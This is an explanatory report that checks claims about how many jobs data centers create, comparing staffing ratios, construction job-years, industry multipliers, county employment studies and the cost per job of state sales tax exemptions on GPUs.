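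Both numbers are estimates, not headcounts. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), the University of Georgia study behind the summary, projected staffing from each data center's floor area, power rating and type, then used an economic model to add jobs at suppliers and at businesses where employees spend their pay. Georgia's capacity is also uncertain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that nearly 2,160 megawatts were under construction in metro Atlanta at the end of 2024, more than double the existing capacity, which was therefore below 1,080 megawatts. Even if existing capacity doubled during 2025, the 5,471 jobs would come to about 2.5 per megawatt. That is well above the senators' ratio, as expected for a total that includes jobs outside the data centers.

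The Georgia study also found that data centers almost always have fewer than 100 workers and more often fewer than 50. Justice and Shepherd were describing facilities of tens of thousands of square feet, which are small by current standards. They expected the average Georgia data center to reach about 68 megawatts by 2030. If staffing stayed the same, a data center of that size would have about 0.7 workers per megawatt with a staff of 50, and about 1.5 with a staff of 100.

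### Meta's Louisiana campus and other very large sites

Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, would draw 4,500 megawatts, so at one worker per megawatt it would have 4,500 permanent workers. When Meta and Louisiana's economic development agency announced the project in December 2024, they said it would create 500 or more permanent jobs. Five hundred jobs would be about one for every nine megawatts.

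The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta because the project's expected cost has grown from $10 billion, when the company made the promise, to $50 billion. The larger campus will probably need more people than Meta first planned for. But even if the company tripled its promise to 1,500 jobs, that would be only one job for every three megawatts.

Floor area gives a much better estimate than power here. The original plan was for about 4 million square feet of buildings. At JLARC's ratio of one worker per 5,000 square feet, they would need about 800 people, reasonably close to Meta's 500 or more. JLARC's ratio comes from ordinary data centers, which use much less electricity per square foot than AI data centers. Filling the same space with AI chips increases power use many times over but doesn't require a matching increase in guards, electricians or technicians.

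Even 500 people could fill about 100 posts around the clock if they all worked shifts. With 4,500 workers, Meta could fill 900, and it is hard to see what so many people would do there at night.

Evidence from other companies' plans is mixed. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, announced $50 billion of data center investment in November 2025 with 800 permanent jobs, according to Food & Water Watch. The investment is the same as Meta's campus now requires, and the number of jobs is broadly similar, although a dollar may not buy the same capacity in both cases. Oracle's forecast averages about 1,600 workers per site, more than three times the minimum Meta promised for what will be one of the largest campuses in the country. Oracle may be counting its customers' staff and a wider range of contractors, or it may be too optimistic.

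Virginia's investment records also suggest that newer data centers employ fewer permanent workers per dollar invested. Food & Water Watch calculated one permanent job for every $13 million invested in the state's data centers since 1990, but only one for every $54 million from 2020 through late 2025. Inflation and more expensive equipment explain some of the change, so staffing per megawatt did not necessarily fall fourfold.

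The senators' 100-megawatt example is large for Virginia, where the average site draws about 34 megawatts, but small compared with the campuses that AI companies are now planning. A 100-megawatt campus of older buildings staffed at the Virginia average would have about 160 workers, including contractors. A single new 100-megawatt building with the same staff as JLARC's typical building would have 50. The senators' estimate of 100 falls between the two and is reasonable, and it best fits a site of conventional data centers when only employees are counted.

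One worker per megawatt is probably too low for a 10-megawatt colocation building, perhaps by half or more. It is much too high for a campus of several thousand megawatts, and makes the project look like a better source of jobs than it is. In Richland Parish, the senators' ratio would give nine times as many permanent jobs as Meta originally promised.

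## Construction jobs and the industry's national totals

Building a data center takes many more people than running one, but for a much shorter time. The industry's national job totals are larger still and include people who never work at a data center.

### The construction workforce

Data center companies told JLARC that about 1,500 people are on site at the height of construction. A single building usually takes 12 to 18 months, and a campus can take five years or more. Surveyors and equipment operators prepare the land, and other crews put up the steel frame and concrete walls. Electricians install the cables, electrical equipment and generators, while pipefitters and air-conditioning technicians install the cooling system. Many of these jobs pay well and do not require a college degree. An electrician in Virginia starts at about $24 an hour (roughly $50,000 a year before overtime) and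 can earn about $56 an hour (roughly $116,000 a year) once fully trained.

Most of the 1,500 are not there for the whole project, because each trade comes when its part of the work is ready. YazdanPanah (2026), in *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn’t Power, It’s People*, estimated that a 64-megawatt hyperscale building of about 500,000 square feet would take 1.1 million hours of work over 20 months, an average of about 317 full-time workers. The site would need about 750 workers at its busiest stage, so the average is 42 percent of the peak. These are planning estimates based on industry benchmarks, not payroll records. The article also quotes a range of 0.7 to 2.0 construction workers per megawatt at the peak, which is clearly too low because it would mean at most 128 people for this building.

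Reliable figures for the share of workers who come from outside the area are hard to find, and the share probably varies widely. YazdanPanah tested whether a typical Midwestern labor market could staff a data center's construction, using a benchmark of 50 potential candidates for each opening. For a project with 300 workers, only the supply of structural steel and mechanical insulation workers fell short. A project with 750 also strained the supply of electricians, pipefitters, sheet metal workers and several other trades. Developers are therefore most likely to bring in outside workers for specialized jobs at the busiest stage, especially in rural areas.

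Nick Lee Romagnolo, an Amazon Web Services official, described this practice in *Data Centers and the Local Workforce*, a paper by the labor market data company Lightcast. "We would bring in travelers from other places," he said, but he added that workers are now scarce across the country and Amazon has to invest in local training. Travelers rent rooms and buy meals near the site, but probably spend much of their pay at home.

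Northern Virginia depends less on traveling workers because it has so much local work. An electrical workers' union there told JLARC that its apprenticeship program had grown from 300 to 500 apprentices per course over several years because of demand from data centers. When one project ends, many workers can move to another in the state.

### Comparing temporary and permanent work

A job-year is one person's work for one year, and it allows a comparison between temporary and permanent jobs. If a building like the ones JLARC describes takes 18 months to build and employs an average of 1,000 construction workers, construction would provide 1,500 job-years. A permanent staff of 50 would provide 1,000 job-years over 20 years and would need 30 years to match the construction total.

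This helps the industry's case, since critics who count only permanent jobs would leave out more than half of the work. The difference in total pay is smaller. JLARC's consultants put average pay at about $75,000 per direct job in the construction phase and about $100,000 for permanent workers. At those rates, construction workers would earn about $113 million and permanent workers $100 million.

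But the average of 1,000 workers is an assumption, and it looks too high. If the average is 42 percent of the peak, as in YazdanPanah's estimate, a peak of 1,500 workers means an average of about 630 and a total of 950 job-years.

Virginia's statewide figures give a similar result. JLARC's consultants estimated that data centers supported about 28,000 construction workers a year. Companies built over a quarter of the state's 63 million square feet of data centers in 2022 and 2023, or about 8 million square feet a year. Together, these figures imply roughly 900 job-years for a 250,000-square-foot building.

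YazdanPanah's total of 1.1 million hours is far less work, equal to about 530 job-years, or 265 for a building half the size. The totals may differ partly because the companies that told JLARC about 1,500 workers were thinking of larger projects than the 250,000-square-foot building with 50 permanent staff.

| Basis of the estimate, for a 250,000-square-foot building | Construction job-years | Years for 50 permanent workers to match it |
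|---|---|---|
| Assumed average of 1,000 workers for 18 months | 1,500 | 30 |
| JLARC's peak, with YazdanPanah's ratio of average to peak | 950 | 19 |
| Virginia's construction workforce, divided by new floor space | About 900 | About 18 |
| YazdanPanah's building, scaled to half its size | About 265 | About 5 |

The two middle estimates seem the most reasonable because they use Virginia's figures without assuming that the site stays almost full throughout. By those estimates, construction provides nearly as much work as the first 20 years of operation. That is a substantial benefit, but it is concentrated in a year or two, and some of it goes to people who live elsewhere.

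Construction jobs last longer when a company keeps building on the same campus. If a company put up five such buildings one after another, with an average of 1,000 workers, the work would last seven and a half years and provide 7,500 job-years. The permanent staff would grow to 250 and provide 5,000 job-years over 20 years at each building. The ratio of construction to permanent job-years is the same as for one building, but an electrician could work at the campus for seven and a half years, longer than many people stay in a permanent job.

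George Mason University (2022) found that specialized contractors in Northern Virginia had continuous work on new data centers and expansions. A region with this much work risks becoming dependent on construction that will eventually slow down. One contractor and supplier told JLARC that data centers made up a third to a half of its current projects and nearly two-thirds of its backlog.

The same dependence appears in JLARC's estimate that data centers supported about 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia. Construction and the initial purchase of equipment accounted for about 59,000 of them, or 80 percent. JLARC concluded that the industry would have to keep growing to maintain its economic impact, and expected it to do so for at least the near future.

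National claims about construction jobs can also count the same worker more than once. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed, projected that US data centers would generate 4.7 million temporary construction jobs, according to CBS News. Companies have announced or begun about 3,000 data centers, so the projection works out to nearly 1,600 jobs each, close to JLARC's peak for a single site. If the group added up the workers at each site, an electrician who worked on five data centers would count as five jobs.

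### How an input-output model produces a job total

JLARC's estimate of 74,000 jobs and the best-known national totals both come from input-output models. These models start with a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. If data center operators spend $100 million, the model estimates how much goes to electricity companies, security firms, repair companies and other suppliers. It then estimates what those suppliers buy from their own suppliers, and so on.

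Each round of spending is smaller than the last because some of the money goes to savings, taxes or businesses outside the area. If people and businesses spent half of every dollar they received within the area, each original dollar would produce $1 + $0.50 + $0.25 and so on, for a total of $2 of spending. The model converts spending into jobs using each industry's typical number of workers per dollar of output.

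Economists divide the results into three groups:

- Direct jobs are in the industry under study.
- Indirect jobs are at its suppliers, and at their suppliers.
- Induced jobs are at businesses where all these workers spend their pay, such as shops and restaurants.

The multiplier is usually the total number of jobs divided by the number of direct jobs. For data center operations in Virginia, JLARC's consultants estimated 4,373 direct jobs, 6,615 indirect jobs and 3,830 induced jobs, which gives a multiplier of about 3.4. Some of the indirect jobs are inside the data centers, because the consultants counted guards and electricians who work there full time as indirect if a contractor employs them.

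The construction phase had about 35,000 direct jobs, including 7,000 in making and installing computer equipment. Another 24,000 were indirect or induced.

### PwC's million direct jobs

The consulting firm PwC estimated in *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026) that the industry had 1,005,080 direct jobs in 2024 and supported 5,495,100 jobs in all. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, commissioned the study. NetChoice repeats the larger number in its fact sheet.

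Of the other 4.5 million jobs, PwC attributed about 2.8 million to the industry's operations and 1.7 million to capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. The total rose by about 781,000 jobs between 2023 and 2024. Capital spending accounted for nearly four-fifths of that increase, while direct employment in the industry rose by only 300 jobs.

PwC's count of direct jobs does not include construction workers, employees of electricity companies or people who make equipment, so NetChoice is wrong to describe the million workers as "building and running" data centers. PwC counted all the jobs in federal industry category 518210, which covers computing infrastructure, data processing, web hosting and related services. It then added part of the workforce in neighboring computer services industries, reasoning that many companies there also provide data center services.

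The federal category includes many people who don't work in data centers. In Virginia in 2016, only 15 percent of the category's jobs were in data centers, according to JLARC's consultants. Most of the others were in services such as document scanning and software development, often for the federal government. The category also misses some data center workers because their employers are classified under telecommunications or other industries. PwC's additions from neighboring industries could help count these workers, but they don't remove the unrelated jobs.

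The effect is easiest to see in Virginia, where PwC counted 47,870 direct jobs in 2023, almost six times JLARC's estimate of employees and contractors combined.

PwC's ranking of the states also looks more like a ranking by population than by data center capacity. PwC puts California first, followed by Texas and Florida, and gives Florida about 50 percent more direct jobs than Virginia. Food & Water Watch made the same objection to an earlier edition of the study. It calculated that Virginia had about a third of the country's data center capacity in 2024 but only 4 percent of the jobs in the federal category.

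Nationally, PwC's direct figure is about 44 times Food & Water Watch's estimate that as few as 23,000 people worked in data centers in 2024. Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) reports 501,000 data center workers in 2023, but it probably counted everyone in the broader data processing and hosting industry, which has about that many employees. The Census figure is about 22 times Food & Water Watch's estimate of people in the buildings, and PwC's wider definition roughly doubles the Census figure.

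Part-time work also explains a little of the difference, because PwC counts part-time and self-employed jobs as full jobs. Food & Water Watch's number may be too low, because the group scaled it up from Virginia. If 15 percent of the 501,000 workers in the Census Bureau's count worked in data centers, the total would be about 75,000, which is more than three times Food & Water Watch's estimate but less than a tenth of PwC's. This is only a rough check, because the 15 percent share is old and comes from a single state.

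An earlier edition of PwC's report put direct jobs in 2023 at 603,000, according to Food & Water Watch. PwC then adopted the wider definition, and its 2026 edition put the figure at 1,004,780. Digital Realty probably took its January figure of more than 600,000 from the earlier edition. Both editions gave a total of about 4.7 million jobs for 2023, so the number of other jobs per direct job fell from almost seven to under four for the same year.

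These numbers are easy to misread. The trade publication PPC Land described PwC's multiplier as the number of jobs for every worker "inside a data center". *Economic contributions of U.S. data centers, 2023-2024* (2026), on the Data Center Coalition's website, says the industry "directly employed 1,005,080 people", but PwC counted jobs, and one person can hold two.

The wide definition also affects most of the 5.5 million total. About 3.8 million of those jobs are either direct jobs at the businesses that PwC defined as the data center industry or result from those businesses' operations. The 1.7 million jobs from capital spending have a firmer basis, because PwC used estimates of what large cloud companies spend on data centers. But few of those jobs are in construction. Construction makes up only 3.7 percent of all indirect and induced jobs, or about 166,000, while services make up more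 than half.

### Multipliers and their limits

PwC's multiplier of 5.5 is for the whole country and includes a year of very high capital spending, so it is a poor guide to how many jobs a new data center would bring to a town. A small area has fewer suppliers, so more of the money is spent elsewhere. Lightcast modeled a data center in Laredo, Texas, and found that 100 permanent jobs would support only another 74 in the metropolitan area.

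| Area and activity | Total jobs per direct job |
|---|---|
| United States, operations and capital spending (PwC) | 5.5 |
| United States, operations only (PwC) | 3.8 |
| Virginia, operations (JLARC) | 3.4 |
| Laredo, operations (Lightcast) | 1.74 |
| Virginia, construction phase (JLARC) | 1.7 |
| Laredo, construction (Lightcast) | 1.44 |

The subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First says in eWeek's *WSJ Debunks AI Data Centers Jobs Myth* that data centers buy very little from nearby communities apart from electricity and water, which is another reason to expect a small local effect.

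PwC says its totals are jobs the industry "supported", not jobs it newly created, and asks readers to interpret them with caution. Lightcast calls its numbers "back-of-the-envelope" estimates that are good enough for comparing one project with another. Input-output models are among the most common tools in regional economics, partly because they show which suppliers depend on an industry. PwC's total also leaves out any jobs at businesses that use data center services to grow. These are good reasons for using the models to describe an industry, but not for using a national multiplier to promise jobs to a county.

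The most serious objection is that the models do not account for workers who leave other jobs. The economist Hicks points out in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that the models measure gross jobs, counting every data center opening as an additional job for the region. If an electrician leaves a housing project to work on a data center and the housing builder cannot find a replacement, total employment in the region does not rise. The shortage of skilled workers makes this likely, at least in the short term.

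Hicks compared employment in Texas counties before and after data centers opened with employment in counties that had none. Each opening was associated with about 195 more jobs in nonresidential building construction. He found no statistically significant increase in construction employment as a whole, which suggests that some workers may have moved from other kinds of construction. The result for all construction is less certain, because counties that later got data centers were already growing differently from the rest.

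The objection weakens over several years if higher demand leads more people to train. Virginia's larger apprenticeship classes are a sign that this can happen. Even then, some apprentices would otherwise have had other jobs, so the net gain would be smaller than the model's total.

Input-output models also assume fixed ratios. If spending doubles, the estimated number of jobs doubles, even if suppliers have spare capacity or wages rise because workers are scarce. The ratios can be wrong for data centers. JLARC's consultants found that their software's standard data showed the industry spending less than 1 percent of its output on electricity, while companies said electricity was about 40 percent of their operating costs. Correcting the electricity figure alone lowered the multiplier for operations by about 20 percent. The software also overstated wages.

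A model of one project also leaves out what else the same money, land or workers could have produced. JLARC's consultants tried to account for this by estimating how many jobs Virginia would support if it ended its data center tax exemption, then worth $573 million a year, and spent the money on other government services. That spending would support about 5,100 jobs, which lowers the industry's contribution from 74,000 jobs to a net total of about 69,000. The comparison favors data centers because it assumes none would have operated in Virginia without the exemption.

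Lightcast instead compared data centers with other employers in Laredo. It estimated that 100 data center jobs would support 174 jobs in all and $8.2 million in earnings. The same number of jobs in machinery repair would support 157 jobs and $7.9 million, and in homebuilding, 148 jobs and $8.0 million. Warehousing ranked lowest, with 130 jobs and $5.0 million. Data centers ranked highest, but the comparison assumes the same number of direct jobs in each industry, and some distribution centers employ far more people than a data center of the same size.

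## Local employment after a data center opens

A data center can raise a county's employment by more than the number of people who work at it, or by less if it hires people away from other local employers. To measure the net effect, economists compare employment in the county after the data center opens with an estimate, based on other counties, of what employment would have been without it.

In 2025 and 2026, at least five research teams published estimates of how a data center's opening affects local employment. One found no lasting effect in Texas, while the national studies mostly found modest gains.

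### Why simple comparisons overstate the effect

Data center companies need high-voltage power, fiber-optic connections and large plots of land, and places that have these often attract other employers. In a national study completed in May 2026, the economists Bahar and Wright looked at counties that received their first large data center in 2008 or later. Private employment in those counties had already grown 13.6 percent between 2003 and 2007, compared with 7.8 percent elsewhere.

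A simple comparison overstates a data center's effect on employment because it includes growth that would have happened anyway. When Bahar and Wright used a standard regression, private employment appeared to rise by about 15 percent after a data center opened. When they accounted for earlier growth, the estimate fell to between 4 and 5 percent.

Their main method, synthetic control, compares a county that has a data center with a weighted average of counties that don't. Researchers choose the weights so that the average matches the county's employment as closely as possible before the data center opened. The difference in employment after the opening is the estimated effect.

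Suppose a data center opens in County A in 2015, and Counties B and C never get one:

| Private jobs (invented figures) | 2010 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A, with a data center | 50,000 | 55,000 | 62,400 |
| County B | 40,000 | 42,000 | 44,000 |
| County C | 60,000 | 68,000 | 76,000 |
| Half of B plus half of C | 50,000 | 55,000 | 60,000 |

Before 2015, County B grew more slowly than County A and County C grew faster, but their average matched A exactly. By 2021, A had 2,400 more jobs than that average, so the estimated effect is 4 percent. Comparing A with B alone would have made the effect look more than twice as large.

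The method gives the wrong answer if something else, such as a new factory, raises employment in County A after 2015. Averaging the results for many counties reduces this risk, but it does not help if companies regularly choose places where growth is about to speed up.

### Bahar and Wright's first estimates

Bahar and Wright collected opening dates for about 770 data centers. They estimated many of the dates from when a building first appeared on OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. Their sample had 93 counties that got their first data center of more than 100,000 square feet between 2008 and 2024. They left out established hubs such as Northern Virginia. For each of the 93, they built a comparison from the 200 counties closest to it in employment, out of about 3,000 without a large data center.

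The effect on total private employment grew slowly, from 0.4 percent in the opening year to 1.6 percent after three years and about 4 percent after six. Construction employment rose immediately and was 11 percent higher after six years. Employment in the information sector, which includes data centers, telecommunications, publishing and broadcasting, was 22 percent higher. In the median county, this amounted to about 4,400 private jobs, including 700 in construction and 500 in information.

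Average weekly wages rose by about 3 percent for existing workers as well as new hires. House prices rose by 2 percent, an increase that was not statistically significant. The population did not grow measurably faster, so most of the jobs probably went to residents and commuters.

Information-sector employment rose by 43 percent in counties with only hyperscale sites but did not change significantly in counties with only colocation sites. The hyperscale counties are much smaller than the colocation counties, so the increase was only 290 jobs. However, the difference in growth remained large when Bahar and Wright compared counties of similar size. They suggest that hyperscale campuses attract fiber contractors and other technical suppliers, while colocation tenants often keep their technical staff elsewhere.

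Bahar and Wright also checked whether host counties had taken jobs from their neighbors. Employment in counties next to hyperscale sites rose slightly for a few years, then returned to about the level the comparison predicted. Across commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, employment was 1.7 percent higher after six years. Neither result suggests that nearby counties lost many jobs, though workers could have come from farther away.

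The total of 4,400 jobs is hard to believe. The median county in the sample had two large data centers, and Bahar and Wright put the staff of a typical hyperscale campus at 50 to 200. Even with 200 workers at each site, the total would imply 10 other jobs in the county for every job inside the data centers. Their calculation for the median hyperscale county gives a more plausible ratio of 2.3, assuming 125 workers per site. The larger figure comes partly from applying a similar percentage to a county with about three times as many jobs.

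In percentage terms, total employment grew no more in counties with four or more data centers than in counties with one. Bahar and Wright conclude that the first data center produces most of the gain. But the same pattern would appear if these counties were growing for reasons unrelated to data centers.

Their statistical tests are inconclusive. To check their result, they gave 300 counties without large data centers made-up opening dates and measured the "effect" in each. After six years, 63 percent of these counties had a gap at least as large as the average for the real data center counties. This test is strict because it compares an average with single counties, which vary much more. Still, it shows that gaps of 4 percent are common in counties without large data centers.

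### The August revision and the 100 to 200 jobs

In their magazine article, Bahar and Wright called the 22 percent rise in information jobs "the least settled of our findings" because data center counties had been growing faster from the start.

*New evidence on data center employment effects*, dated 10 August 2026 by the Washington research organization Brookings, summarizes results for about 1,500 data centers. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among Brookings' donors.) This time, Bahar and Wright compared places where companies had built data centers with places where companies had canceled 52 announced projects. Companies had chosen both groups of places, so the two should be more alike. The comparison could still be wrong if companies canceled projects because of local problems, such as a power shortage, that also held back other employers.

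| Effect of a first large data center | May 2026 paper | August 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Total private employment | Up 4–5% | No figure |
| Related industries | Information up 22% | Data processing up 56%, telecommunications up 43% |
| Wages | Up about 3% | No change |
| House prices | Up 2%, not significant | Up 2–5% |
| Jobs in a typical county | About 4,400 | Roughly 100–200 |

The two job counts in the last row cover different groups of workers. The 4,400 jobs are the 4 to 5 percent rise in all private employment. The 100 to 200 jobs come from the increases in data processing and telecommunications, and Brookings says the number depends on the type of facility. Citing "4 to 5 percent, or 100 to 200 jobs" combines a withdrawn estimate with a newer one for a much smaller group of workers.

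Many of the 100 to 200 jobs are probably inside the data centers. *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, a May 2026 note by the economists Bahar and Wright, attributes the growth in data processing jobs to the operators' own on-site staff. The telecommunications jobs are better evidence of a wider benefit, and they appeared only in hyperscale counties.

### No lasting effect in Texas

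Hicks, of Ball State University, compared all 254 Texas counties before and after data centers opened, using the state's list of data centers that receive tax incentives. His method, difference-in-differences, works only if counties with and without data centers were growing at the same rate beforehand.

Hicks estimated that each opening added 153 jobs in data processing and hosting, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. His estimate for the information sector as a whole was slightly below zero. He concluded that data centers do hire people but that losses elsewhere in the sector cancel out the gains. Some workers may only have moved between statistical categories. Nationwide, wired telecommunications lost 294,000 jobs after 2010 while data processing gained 256,000, and Hicks suspects that many workers moved from the first category to the second.

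Hicks's study is stronger evidence that the effect on total employment is uncertain than that it is zero. His main method could not give a reliable answer because the two groups of counties had been growing at different rates before the data centers opened. A second analysis, which followed employment before and after each opening, found no net growth. But a data center with 50 employees would be very hard to detect in the employment figures of a large urban county.

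In Ball State CBER's *A Data Center Study* (October 2025), Hicks reported one possible exception. Data centers larger than 100,000 square feet seemed to increase professional and technical employment, though many places had no gain. However, in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets: Evidence from the Texas Experience* (2026), the journal version of 9 November, Hicks, Boyce and colleagues found only a brief rise in these jobs before opening and a short-term increase in construction. They concluded that neither large nor small data centers attract clusters of technology employers.

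The Texas results conflict with Bahar and Wright's May estimate of 4 to 5 percent, but much less with their August estimate. A gain of 100 to 200 jobs, many of them in the data center itself, could easily go unnoticed in Hicks's data. The studies also differ because Hicks included the large Texas cities and counted every additional data center, while Bahar and Wright left out the established hubs and measured what happened after the first data center.

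### Other national studies

In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, Yue and Zeng (2026) compared counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer term. The gains were not limited to construction, according to KERA News' *Are data centers actually going to help the economy?* (2026).

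Almost all of the benefit went to metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent. In less populous counties the effect was negligible. *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, a summary from Georgia Tech, where Yue and Zeng work, explains that rural data centers have few permanent workers and bring in many specialized services from outside the county. The two researchers did find a small drop in rural unemployment.

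Bahar and Wright's May paper instead reports a larger percentage gain in rural counties than in urban ones, but it counts a county as rural if it had fewer jobs than the sample median of about 105,000. Many of these "rural" counties are probably metropolitan by Yue and Zeng's definition, so Yue and Zeng's result is the better guide for a sparsely populated county.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to avoid the problem of site selection. They predicted where data centers would grow from two older facts about each county: its distance from long-distance fiber connections and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They combined these with the growth of data centers abroad, which no American county could have caused. They estimated how employment changed between 1995 and 2020 in counties where they predicted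 more growth.

Employment rose by 3.9 percent for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue. Comparing counties only within the same state lowered the estimate to 2.6 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. The method is also open to the objection that a county with many college students or graduates in 1980 might have grown quickly after 1995 without any data centers. Bahar and Wright had a similar problem when they tried to predict data centers from high-voltage substations. The substations also predicted growth in manufacturing and finance, which data centers should hardly affect.

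In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the college measure with one based on terrain, because terrain affects the cost of building fiber routes. The new measure did not predict county growth before the data center boom, which makes it more convincing. They again found lasting gains in employment.

A fifth team, at the MIT Center for Real Estate, studied 1,584 data centers that opened between 2000 and 2023. Corbett (2026), in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*, reports a gain of about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt after three to five years. Most of these jobs were in transportation and warehousing or in professional and technical services, with little effect on shops and restaurants. The data centers may not have caused the growth in warehousing jobs, because warehouses also need large plots of land with good transport links and may be growing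 in the same places.

### Gigawatt campuses and the competing job claims

These studies mostly measure data centers from before the AI boom. Bahar and Wright's employment data end in 2024, so their six-year results come only from counties whose first large data center opened by 2018. The median large data center in their source database covers 211,000 square feet, about one-twentieth of the floor area Meta first planned in Louisiana.

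It is also unclear whether newer sites have larger effects. Bahar and Wright found a gain of 6.4 percent in counties where the first data center opened between 2015 and 2019, compared with 2.9 percent for 2008 to 2014. In Texas, however, Hicks found larger effects for earlier data centers. He suggests that installation may now require less labor, though he had fewer years of data for the newer sites.

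The MIT ratio does not hold for the largest projects. At 2.74 jobs per megawatt, Meta's 4,500-megawatt campus would add more than 12,000 jobs in Richland Parish, which has only about 20,000 residents, including children and retired people. The same ratio gives 274 jobs for a 100-megawatt site.

The senators' figure of 100 permanent jobs for a site of that size includes only on-site workers, so it probably understates the total job gain in a metropolitan area with many suppliers, though it may be close to the total in a rural county.

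The industry's larger claims have much less support. *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) claims that such a data center can also support 5,200 jobs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published it on 15 October 2026, a week after the senators' findings became public. Its jobs figure is at least 26 times Bahar and Wright's August estimate for a typical county, though theirs covers only two industries. It also exceeds the 4,400 jobs in their May paper, which included construction and usually the effect of more than one data center. The Chamber's number could be accurate as a count of every job connected to the project, including temporary jobs and jobs in other states, but none of the five teams found evidence that one mid-sized data center adds that many jobs to its county.

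## The sales tax exemption on GPUs and its cost per job

States give up tax revenue to attract data centers, much of it by exempting equipment such as servers, chips and cooling machinery from sales tax. Scott cites a Good Jobs First count of 36 states with economic development subsidies specifically for data centers. BriefGlance's *The Price of Progress* summarizes a Bloomberg Tax report that counts 38 states with data center tax breaks.

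### Who qualifies and what the exemption covers

Virginia has offered its exemption since 2010. To qualify, a company generally has to invest at least $150 million in a data center and create at least 50 jobs that pay at least 1.5 times the prevailing average wage, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It must also sign an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP). The thresholds are lower in some economically distressed areas, where VEDP requires as few as 10 jobs.

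The exemption covers servers, routers and other computer equipment, along with chillers and backup generators. It excludes ordinary building improvements and most software sold separately from the equipment, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Tenants of a colocation building can use it too. The exemption also covers upgrades and replacements, so a company that replaces its chips after five years avoids the tax again.

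Virginia's exemption runs until 30 June 2035. A company can extend it to 2040 by investing $35 billion and creating 1,000 jobs, only 100 of which must meet the higher wage standard. An extension to 2050 requires $100 billion of investment.

Texas has fewer job requirements. Its tax code requires at least $200 million of investment and 20 jobs at a smaller data center. The exemption lasts up to 15 years for smaller sites and up to 20 for larger ones, as Cobler and Mahajan reported in The Texas Tribune (2026). Kansas's exemption began in July 2025 and covers construction costs as well as equipment. It requires $250 million of investment and 20 jobs within two years of opening, according to Scott.

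| State and rule | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs | Jobs per $1 billion at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, standard exemption | $150 million | 50 | 333 |
| Texas, smaller data centers | $200 million | 20 | 100 |
| Kansas | $250 million | 20 | 80 |
| Virginia, extension to 2040 | $35 billion | 1,000 | 29 |

The job requirements do not rise with the size of the investment. A company that spent $10 billion in Kansas would still need only 20 workers to qualify. Utah uses floor area instead of jobs, and a data center qualifies if it has at least 150,000 square feet, according to the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026).

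In Virginia, a company can use the exemption before it meets its investment and job targets, according to VEDP's *Virginia Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Information Packet*. State law requires each agreement to set a timetable and specify what the company must repay if it misses the targets. In Texas, the state comptroller can revoke the exemption and collect the unpaid tax with penalties and interest.

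These penalties partly protect states if a project fails, but they do little to raise the number of jobs if it succeeds. Virginia requires at least 50 jobs, which is about the staff of one typical building. An AI data center that costs $40 million per megawatt would reach the state's $150 million threshold with less than 4 megawatts. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026), which supports exempting the equipment, agrees that large hyperscale sites can often meet the requirements easily.

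### The tax on a gigawatt of chips

The senators' estimate that GPUs make up 39 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center probably comes from the research firm Bernstein. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, gives the same percentage from Bernstein's analysis and a total cost of about $35 billion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, put the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion. In June 2026 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn estimated that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

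Press accounts of the senators' findings give the percentage without a total cost. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $40 billion, the sales tax is 6 percent, and the site has 1,000 permanent workers, the senators' ratio of one per megawatt:

1. The GPUs cost 39 percent of $40 billion, or $15.6 billion.
2. Sales tax on them would be 6 percent of $15.6 billion, or $936 million.
3. Divided among 1,000 jobs, the tax forgone is $936,000 per job.

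The 6 percent rate is realistic. Virginia's data center companies reported a tax benefit equal to 5.9 percent of their exempt purchases in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The cost per job depends more on the cost of the site than on the tax rate, as the table shows.

| Cost of a one-gigawatt site | GPUs at 39 percent | Sales tax forgone at 6 percent | Per job, with 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
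| $35 billion (Bernstein) | $13.7 billion | $819 million | $819,000 |
| $40 billion (assumed here) | $15.6 billion | $936 million | $936,000 |
| $47 billion (Foxconn) | $18.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.1 million |
| $60 billion (Nvidia's upper figure) | $23.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 million |

These amounts leave out the other equipment that a state exempts. In Virginia, exempt equipment and software came to $33.2 billion in fiscal 2025, or 68 percent of what the companies invested. At that share, a $40 billion site would save about $1.6 billion, or $1.6 million per job. Foxconn's estimate implies a similar share, because 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each would cost $32.4 billion, or 69 percent of the total. The tax on those racks would be about $1.9 billion, as much as Virginia gave up on all its data centers in fiscal 2025.

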